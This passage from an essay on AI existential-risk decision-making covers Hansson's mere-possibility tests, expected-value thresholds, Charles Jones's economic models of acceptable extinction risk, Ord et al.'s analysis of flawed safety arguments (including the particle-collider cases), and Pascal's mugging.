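Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle course of this kind. He agrees with the critics that reflection on speculative technologies is not applied ethics, but he still thinks it worth doing. He calls it explorative philosophy, and he wants it to separate what people know about an imagined future from what they suppose. According to Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald*, he divides the imagined future into components, including assumptions that certain things will continue as before and "ad hoc" assumptions that have no basis in knowledge. Analysts can then assess each component and compare the imagined future with others.

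The intelligence explosion scenario is worth breaking into its components. Part of it is based on measurement, such as the growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. It also assumes continuity, meaning that money, electricity and chips keep arriving and no war or law stops the research. The assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence was close to ad hoc when I. J. Good wrote in 1965, but researchers can now test parts of it by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. For a catastrophe to follow, the resulting machines must also act against people's interests, and people must fail to stop them. People who disagree about the scenario can use this list to find which component they disagree about.

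Grunwald's approach has critics within technology assessment. Knud Böhle (2015), in *Desorientierung der TA oder Orientierungsgewinn?*, objects to his conclusion that assessors who lack solid knowledge of a technology's consequences can only interpret visions and the debates about them. Böhle wants assessors to focus on practice and the development process, even for very new technologies. *On "not having a future"* argues that assessors have paid a great deal of attention to the visions of a small elite, and that this attention gives the visions power to push politicians into action. An assessor who carefully critiques the most famous vision may therefore add to its influence and never look at futures without a famous promoter.

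### Who promotes a vision, and why

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies a similar worry to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Promoters exaggerate what a technology will soon do, investors hurry to avoid missing out, and disappointment often follows. In what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can attract money and attention for much longer. Promoters of a vaguely defined technology with countless possible uses can also move on to another promise when one fails, whereas a medicine with one narrow use has trouble recovering from failure.

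The paper attributes the strength of these promises to "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people within science and technology express in scenarios, prototypes and metaphors. Others don't recognise these futures as fiction because they carry scientific authority. They are useful to venture capitalists, who fund companies that have no profits yet in the hope of exponential growth. Warnings can serve the same purpose as promises. The paper argues that investors who present themselves as protectors of humanity's long-term future can make extreme risk-taking look like a moral duty and democratic regulation look outdated.

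Financial interest may well explain why AGI gets so much attention, but it does not show that AGI is impossible or far away, since someone who profits from a claim may still be right. Bostrom (2007) discusses the scientific convention against ad hominem arguments, which attack the person making a claim instead of the claim. Interest does, however, affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose an investor would predict AGI within five years whether or not it was coming. The prediction then carries no information, so it should not change listeners' confidence in AGI. They should become less confident only if investors made such predictions more often when AGI was far away than when it was near.

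The next step is to look for evidence that does not come from the promoters. The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the industry that now profits from it, and METR, which measures the time horizons of AI systems, does not sell those systems. The promises are also easier to check than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests. Forecasters can make predictions about the steps towards a transformed civilisation, as the expert panel in the previous section did for task length, even though nobody can yet verify the transformation itself.

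Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI has no clear definition and is not technically feasible. The complaint about definitions is fair, because forecasts change with wording. Infeasibility would be a real argument against the scenario, but showing it requires technical evidence, which a study of investors' motives cannot provide.

A company that would lose money under a speed limit has a reason to play down catastrophe, while a leading company may have a reason to play it up if strict rules would keep out its rivals. A government can find out who pays for a claim and get measurements from people with no stake in the result, but it cannot correct for these incentives by believing the opposite of what companies tell it.

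### Mere possibility arguments

The analysis of deep hype is most useful for understanding which possibilities people hear about. Hansson warns that people can easily think all the possibilities point one way if wealthy or passionate groups campaign on only one side. His method for dealing with such cases begins with what he calls mere possibility arguments, which are arguments for or against an action based only on the fact that it might have a certain consequence.

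In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) describes two forms of argument from a mere possibility. In the negative form, an action A can lead to B, B is bad, and so nobody should do A. In the positive form, A can lead to B, B is good, and so somebody should do A. Neither form is always mistaken. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded, but a warning that it might be is reason enough to stop.

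The warning against pulling the trigger works because pulling it has no benefit. Hansson contrasts this with research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ. The devices might have toxic effects that nobody discovers for many years, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so the possibility of harm doesn't settle whether to pursue the research.

The main difficulty is that people can construct speculative scenarios without limit. Almost any action, for example, might start a quarrel that ends in a war. If every such possibility counted, nobody could decide anything. Hansson identifies two mistakes people make in response: considering only the possibilities that someone has already mentioned, and choosing the ones that support what they already believe.

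In 2011 he set out a five-step procedure for assessing these arguments. It can be applied to two opposing arguments about AI. One is that self-improving AI might end humanity, so society should stop developing it. The other is that stopping might forfeit a defence or cure that would save humanity, so society should proceed.

### Searching and checking

The first step is to search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions. AI might let a small group seize power permanently, or it might help governments avoid wars. A ban might drive the work into secret laboratories with fewer safeguards. Slowing development might let a less careful rival take the lead. The search has no natural end, so people have to judge when to stop. It seems wise at least to let groups with opposed interests contribute arguments first.

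The second step is a scientific evaluation, which may make an argument more specific or refute it. In 1969, for example, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into itself and destroy life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist.

Science can also justify setting a possibility aside without strictly disproving it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield used falsified data to claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Researchers found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and no one has presented a plausible mechanism. Nobody can prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a case, but Hansson observes that it might cause autism only in the sense that skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream might, and that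 it might equally protect against autism.

Unlike polywater, the argument that AI might end humanity has not been discredited. Some parts of its proposed mechanism have gained support as AI systems have taken on longer and harder tasks. Other parts remain in dispute, especially whether improvements would accelerate and whether people would lose control of the resulting systems. This evaluation makes the argument more specific without confirming or refuting it.

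The opposing argument needs the same treatment, starting with what humanity would need saving from. One possibility is a natural disaster, such as a large asteroid impact. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a trillion. This record is imperfect evidence, because humans could only observe it if they had survived, but it suggests that a delay of a few decades would add very little risk of natural extinction.

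That calculation does not cover dangers that people create, such as an engineered pandemic. Humanity has no long record of surviving those, and AI could help cause one as well as defend against it. The argument based on cures for ordinary diseases has better evidence but lower stakes. Cancer kills people every day, and an earlier cure would save many of them, but cancer will not end humanity. Using the evidence for ordinary cures together with the stakes of extinction combines two separate arguments.

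### Two symmetry tests

The third step consists of two symmetry tests, which Hansson described in his 2005 article. The test of alternative effects applies to a negative argument, which opposes an action A because it might cause B. One looks for an opposite effect, B′, that A might also have. B′ defeats the argument if "B′ is not less plausible than B in the case of A" and it is "at least as urgent to realize B′ as not to realize B".

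Hansson's example is a flying robot the size of an insect. Armies might attack with such robots, which is an argument against developing them. Armies might also use the robots to spy, and if countries that can observe each other are less likely to fight, the robots could prevent a war. An opponent may reply that terrorists would use the robots too, and a supporter may answer that spying robots would leave terrorists fewer places to hide. Hansson does not decide who is right, but he values the exchange because both sides have to reveal their assumptions, such as the assumption that better intelligence makes war less likely.

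In the AI case, A is development, B is the end of humanity, and B′ is a defence that saves it. Saving humanity is as urgent as not destroying it, so the second condition holds. If each side says only that its effect might happen, nobody can tell which effect is more plausible, and Hansson counts this as meeting the first condition. He notes that when the two effects are equally urgent, the test only cancels the original argument. The bare argument for stopping therefore fails, but society does not yet have a reason to proceed.

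Evidence can break this symmetry. Hansson included the plausibility condition partly to prevent people from answering evidence with a mere possibility. The AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament offered only judgements about extinction, but they could give reasons for them. An unspecified defence against an unspecified threat does not offset those reasons. A specific defence against engineered pandemics might, but finding out would require comparing the plausibility of the defence with that of the disaster, and Hansson's tests include no method for doing so.

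In the test of alternative causes, one asks whether the effect would be just as plausible without the action. An argument against action A because it might cause B fails if some effect B′ is "not less plausible in the case of not-A" than B is in the case of A, and preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B. B′ can be the same effect as B. For example, people have objected that nanotechnology could cause a "nano divide" between those who have access to it and those who do not. But any useful technology could create such a divide, including whatever a society funds instead, so this is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

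Positive arguments can fail in the same way. Some supporters of nanotechnology point out that it might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology or something else. Hansson writes that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the hope of cheap fresh water is at most a reason to support research in general.

The fear that AI will end humanity is specific enough to pass the comparison with other technologies, because the proposed mechanism requires machines that surpass people at every intellectual task. But the result also depends on who is deciding. If one country stops while its rivals continue the same work with the same care, the catastrophe remains about as plausible. The argument then gives that country little reason to stop alone, although it may give all of them a reason to stop together. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that Stop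 keeps the technology out of the world.

The argument for proceeding has the same weakness as the one about desalination. A cure might come from ordinary medical research, or from an AI system that designs drugs but cannot improve itself. Supporters of self-improving AI can reasonably reply that a machine far better than any scientist would make every cure more likely. But this reply assumes the same extreme capability as the argument for catastrophe, so anyone who makes it cannot dismiss the dangers of such a machine as science fiction. They can still argue that the machine would be safe, but that claim needs its own evidence.

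### Judging how serious a possibility is

Arguments that survive the tests may still differ greatly in importance. The fourth step is to judge how serious they are by three features: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance.

These features matter because they make a large unforeseen harm more likely. People have probably noticed the worst effects of something they have lived with for centuries, but they can't assume this about something new. If a harm stays in one region or ends after a year, people elsewhere or later can help with the recovery. A small disturbance to a complex system such as an ecosystem can have large effects that nobody can predict or reverse.

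A catastrophe from self-improving AI has all three features: it has no close precedent, the loss could be worldwide and permanent, and the machines would affect economies, governments and much else at once. Losing a cure for an ordinary disease looks less serious by this measure, because people already know what life with the disease is like and the extra deaths end when someone finds a cure another way. Losing a defence against extinction is different because that loss could also be permanent and worldwide.

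These criteria favour existing arrangements, and a society that used only these would neglect familiar harms, such as deaths from coal pollution. The criteria are also an incomplete guide to benefits. The end of poverty would be novel, worldwide and disruptive to many complex systems, but few people would call it a danger for that reason. The fourth step helps to identify which unknown harms deserve investigation, but it cannot show that an unknown harm outweighs a known one.

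### Looking back from the future

The last step is hypothetical retrospection, which aims to find a course of action that people will be able to defend afterward. Decision-makers imagine how each option could turn out. They then look back from each of these futures and ask whether the decision was justified given what people knew when they made it, whether or not it turned out well. The method reflects how people judge real accidents. A company responsible for a fatal accident hardly ever defends the deaths as part of a policy with good results on average. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else.

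Suppose the society in the running example chooses Proceed and suffers the catastrophe, a loss of 1000. The survivors would know that many specialists had warned of the danger and that a speed limit had been available. Officials would struggle to justify ignoring both. If nobody survived, nobody could make this judgement afterwards, so decision-makers have to imagine it on behalf of the people who would have died.

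If the society chooses Stop, it may give up a benefit of 400 and never learn of it. People with incurable diseases could still ask why their government had refused even to try a slower course. Under Pace, the great benefit is 100 smaller, partly because some people die before a cure reaches them, and a catastrophe still means a loss of 300. Officials would have to face the families of those who died waiting if the benefit arrived, or the victims if the catastrophe happened, but they could point to evidence that both a faster and a stricter policy would have been dangerous.

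Pace therefore seems the easiest option to defend, but only if slower development reduces the loss from 1000 to 300. If slower development achieves nothing, Pace ends in the same catastrophe as Proceed, and officials would have to explain why they relied on a measure they had little reason to trust. They might also choose Pace because a middle course protects them from blame. People may also disagree about what counts as a good defence. A parent whose child died of a curable disease may reject an explanation that a survivor of the catastrophe accepts, and hypothetical retrospection gives no rule for deciding between them.

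A decision that was easy to defend at first can also become indefensible later. In the early 1980s, countries around the world permanently barred men who have sex with men from donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, although they could still miss very recent infections. Quite a few countries replaced the ban with a 12-month waiting period, but many still had the lifetime ban when Hansson described the case in 2020. A government that restricts AI because of a speculative scenario could also struggle to lift the restriction once it is no longer justified. The restriction would be easier to lift in time if the government stated at the outset what evidence would be enough to end it.

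## Expected value when the stakes are enormous

Looking back from imagined futures suggests that Pace is the easiest option to defend, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe must be before slowing down is worth the lost benefits. A society can use expected value to calculate that threshold once someone supplies the probabilities and payoffs.

### Thresholds in the running example

Suppose the technology has a 60 percent chance of turning out ordinary, and let p be the chance of catastrophe. The great benefit then has the remaining probability, 0.4 − p. The expected value of Proceed is

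0.6 × 10 + (0.4 − p) × 400 − p × 1000 = 166 − 1400p.

The same calculation gives 124.2 − 600p for Pace and 0 for Stop. Proceed is worth more than Pace when p is zero, but as p rises it loses value more than twice as fast. The two are equal when p is about 5.2 percent, and Pace falls to zero when p is 20.7 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Proceed | Pace | Stop | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
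| 2% | 138 | 112 | 0 | Proceed |
| 10% | 26 | 64 | 0 | Pace |
| 30% | −254 | −56 | 0 | Stop |

All three probabilities fall within the example's assumed range of 2 to 30 percent. People who agree on every payoff can therefore favour different options even if they all calculate correctly.

The thresholds also depend on the other numbers. If the chance of an ordinary outcome is 90 percent instead of 60, there is less to gain, and the thresholds fall to about 1.6 and 6 percent. Pace also depends on the speed limit reducing the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is more than about 750, instead of the assumed 300, Pace is not the best option at any probability. Proceeding at full speed is then best if p is below about 12 percent, and stopping is best if p is higher.

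The size of the catastrophe matters most. If the losses are a hundred times larger, so that Proceed risks 100,000 and Pace risks 30,000, the thresholds fall to about 0.06 and 0.4 percent. A society that uses expected value therefore has to decide how bad the end of humanity would be compared with the benefits of a technology. These payoffs are invented, but economists have tried to derive such payoffs from the value people place on their own lives.

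### How much risk faster growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his simpler model, society runs an advanced AI for some number of years. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Survivors keep the higher consumption forever. Jones made up the 1 percent figure for illustration.

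Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c, with death counting as zero. If consumption grows at rate g and the yearly risk is δ, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT).

Running the AI a little longer brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should continue until the loss and the gain are equal, which happens when

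u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. As people get richer, they give up more consumption to stay alive, and the ratio rises. The AI should run until the ratio reaches 10.

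How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, meaning people are about 55 times richer than today. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. A society with log utility should therefore accept about a one-in-three risk of extinction.

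This result is sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side of the equation is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the same society should never switch the AI on.

Economists measure how fast extra consumption loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. With a coefficient of 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer, so the AI should run for four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, it should run for 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2 percent.

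Jones's richer model treats AI as a single gamble. If humanity survives, consumption either grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2 or, in an extreme singularity, becomes infinite immediately. AI may also cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
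|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. The model discounts future years at 2 percent, partly because people may not live to see them. The maximum utility of 7 enjoyed forever is therefore worth 7 / 0.02 = 350, while ordinary growth without AI is worth 325. Taking the gamble means either gaining 25 or losing 325, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 25 / 350, or 7.1 percent.

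Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy each future year. The prize rises to 7 / 0.015, or about 467. The possible gain rises from 25 to 142, and the acceptable risk rises to 30 percent. Extra consumption is worth little to people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep their value. Halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent.

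In the running example, the catastrophe under Proceed is 2.5 times as bad as the great benefit is good. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, that ratio is 13 to 1 if AI only makes people infinitely rich, and about 2.3 to 1 if it also halves mortality. The example's payoffs are therefore reasonable for a technology that greatly lengthens lives, but far too favourable to development for one that only raises incomes.

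The high figures for longer lives assume that society can get longer lives only by taking the gamble. If ordinary medical research would eventually halve mortality, the gamble only brings the gain forward. Jones also points out that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. His models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

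People also differ in how much they have to gain. A poor person benefits more from extra consumption than a rich person does, and so may reasonably accept a larger risk. In an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Since everyone would share the danger, a founder's willingness to take risks is a poor guide to what a society should accept.

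### What reducing the risk is worth

A society that expects AI to arrive can also pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. This would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year for ten to twenty years if the money removed the whole risk. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, although Jones does not suggest that this was the right amount.

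Since safety spending would probably remove only some of the risk, Jones builds a model with these assumptions:

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk of extinction if society spends nothing | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
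| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With a baseline risk aversion of 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table, the best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in about 33 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

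Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1.

Effectiveness is the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the fraction of a year's GDP that people would give to remove all of that risk. After discounting and ten years of ageing, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing a risk of 0.5 percent is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1 for spending to be worthwhile. If the original risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

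But the baseline figures in the paper's March 2025 version do not seem to fit together. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

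If people pay in all ten years, the condition no longer depends on the number of years. The baseline result is then 0.3 instead of 3, so spending nothing would be best, and the simulation averages are also too high. Large-scale spending could still be worthwhile at a higher risk, starting at around 3 percent if the other baseline values stay the same. That is below the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. Cheaper or more effective safety measures could be worthwhile at much lower risks. Jones's basic point still holds, since avoiding even a 1 percent risk of death is worth a great deal, but the case for spending many percent of GDP depends on what the money can achieve, and little is known about that.

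### When the safety argument may be wrong

Some technologies come with a scientific argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If the stakes are high enough, even a very small probability matters, so people need to know how far to trust the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

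P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose scientists report a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the scientists made a mistake.

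A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results sampled from papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

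Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of the time did not include radioactive heating.

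If the report puts a risk at one in a billion, an error could mean that the true risk is far higher, but it could be lower by at most one in a billion. For the same reason, correcting for possible error hardly matters when the original estimate is high, where it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not rule out every action, even though nobody can be completely certain that, for example, dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, they reply, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. This is close to Hansson's test of alternative causes. It does not resolve the hard cases, in which someone has proposed a mechanism and scientists have an argument that it will not work.

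### The collider case

The best-documented cases of this kind concern particle colliders, which smash particles together at enormous energies. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its RHIC collider, some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The other main fear was that the collider would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more strangelets until nothing was left of the Earth.

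Physicists answered that the Moon and other bodies had survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, fast particles from space. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk from strangelets was below two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied this bound by the world's population, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, gives up to 60,000. That group had written in the first version of its paper that even a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper.

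These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A limit of two in 100 million means only that the astronomical evidence cannot exclude a risk of that size. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and the group that Kent criticised considered those reasons sufficient on their own. Kent's calculation therefore shows that the astronomical limits alone were too weak to justify the reassurance the public received, but not that RHIC was dangerous.

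The argument about exploding stars also had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far more than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the safety case ignored the fact that only survivors can observe the Earth's survival. They corrected for this and still calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

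CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same fears over its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and about 10³¹ in the visible universe.

The comparison has a weak point, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore gave further arguments. Their theories predict that such a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If it were both stable and neutral, dense stars such as white dwarfs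 would have stopped similar ones, and these stars have survived. Ellis and colleagues concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

Ord and colleagues praise this layered case because each argument covers the possibility that the one before it is wrong. If three arguments each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. In practice, arguments by the same experts using the same physics are unlikely to be fully independent.

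A CERN physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only one in 10,000, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the LHC safety case. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for more analysis by people inside and outside physics.

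Their conclusion depends almost entirely on this last probability, and they admit that people have very little idea what it is. A flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger, because the harmful mechanism would still have to exist. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand will find the LHC perfectly acceptable. The formula doesn't determine which figure is right, and the fact that the LHC has run without disaster is only weak evidence, because both sides considered survival overwhelmingly likely. The formula is most useful for showing where further work would help. Independent checks reduce the chance of a shared mistake, while adding another decimal place to the original calculation achieves almost nothing.

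### Pascal's mugging

People can exploit a decision rule that gives weight to tiny probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give him an enormous number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the stranger will do so. The stranger then promises a reward worth more than ten quadrillion times the contents of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value and sets no limit on the value of happy days, he must hand over the wallet.

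Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. Even if Pascal becomes more sceptical as the promises grow, a short phrase can describe a number too large for ordinary scepticism to offset. In a notation Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

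Arguments without magic can have the same structure. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) cites an estimate by Bostrom that a future civilisation could contain 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people today. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* presents this reasoning as a comic dialogue in a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have some minuscule chance of affecting the whole future of humanity.

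Philosophers call a theory fanatical, or reckless, if it ranks even the smallest chance of a large enough gain above any certain good, however great. Fanaticism sounds absurd but is difficult to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

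Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends taking all the deals. A timid theory recommends refusing a deal at some point, even though the reward is vastly greater and the probability almost the same. A theory can avoid both only by violating transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers one ticket to a second, and the second to a third, to prefer the first to the third as well. Such a theory can recommend every deal and still rank the last ticket below the first, but it can't rank the options consistently.

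### Ignoring tiny probabilities and limiting value

The simplest response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. However, the probability of an outcome depends on how detailed its description is. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but it covers countless ways those years could go in detail, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored them all would give no weight to the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

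Any threshold still creates problems. Suppose a government ignores every risk of disaster below one in a million, and then permits a million independent projects, each with a one-in-two-million risk. The chance of at least one disaster is about 39 percent. A threshold can also make a decision depend on a trivial difference in probability. If a slight fall in probability takes a benefit below the threshold, no increase in the benefit's size can compensate.

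The other main response is to limit how valuable an outcome can be. If wellbeing has a maximum, the mugger cannot keep raising the offer, and the devil's later tickets are hardly better than the earlier ones. Jones's utility function with a risk aversion of 2 has such a maximum, which is why even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk.

But Jones limits only the value of consumption in a given year, not the value of additional years and people. With a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption from AI, the acceptable risk of extinction is about 3 percent if mortality stays the same and 91 percent if it halves. As the discount rate with AI approaches zero, the value of the future grows without limit, and the acceptable risk approaches 100 percent. Under this model, extreme risks are therefore acceptable for the sake of longer lives, though not for wealth alone. To prevent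 this, a theory would have to limit the total value of all lives.

A limit on total value also has strange consequences. If the universe already contains enough good lives to bring it close to the maximum, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost nothing. How much it matters to help them would depend on what had happened in distant galaxies. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) objects that rejecting fanaticism can make a decision today depend on events in ancient Egypt that the decision cannot affect. A limit on how bad things can be seems even harder to accept, because it implies that at some point another billion people in agony would make almost no difference.

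Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. But fanaticism has severe drawbacks of its own. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories value even the smallest chance of an infinite reward above every finite good. A government that followed such a theory would have to sacrifice the welfare of its whole population for the likeliest route to an infinite reward, however unlikely that route was.

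Tarsney adds that the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism work less well in realistic cases. A donor who funds research on preventing extinction might raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 percent to 80.0000001 percent. The change is tiny, but neither survival nor extinction is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes may not apply. A theory that limits value can also recommend spending a great deal on such a change if it treats survival as sufficiently better than extinction. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some of these options cannot be ranked and that either choice is rationally permissible.

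### Why estimates of several percent are different

A case is Pascal's mugging only if the probability involved is minuscule. The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to high-stakes cases whatever the probability. Critics sometimes use it to dismiss concern about AI catastrophe, but the median superforecaster put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 2 percent, and the median specialist put it at 12 percent. People buy insurance and wear seat belts against smaller risks, and no sensible threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes would exclude these estimates.

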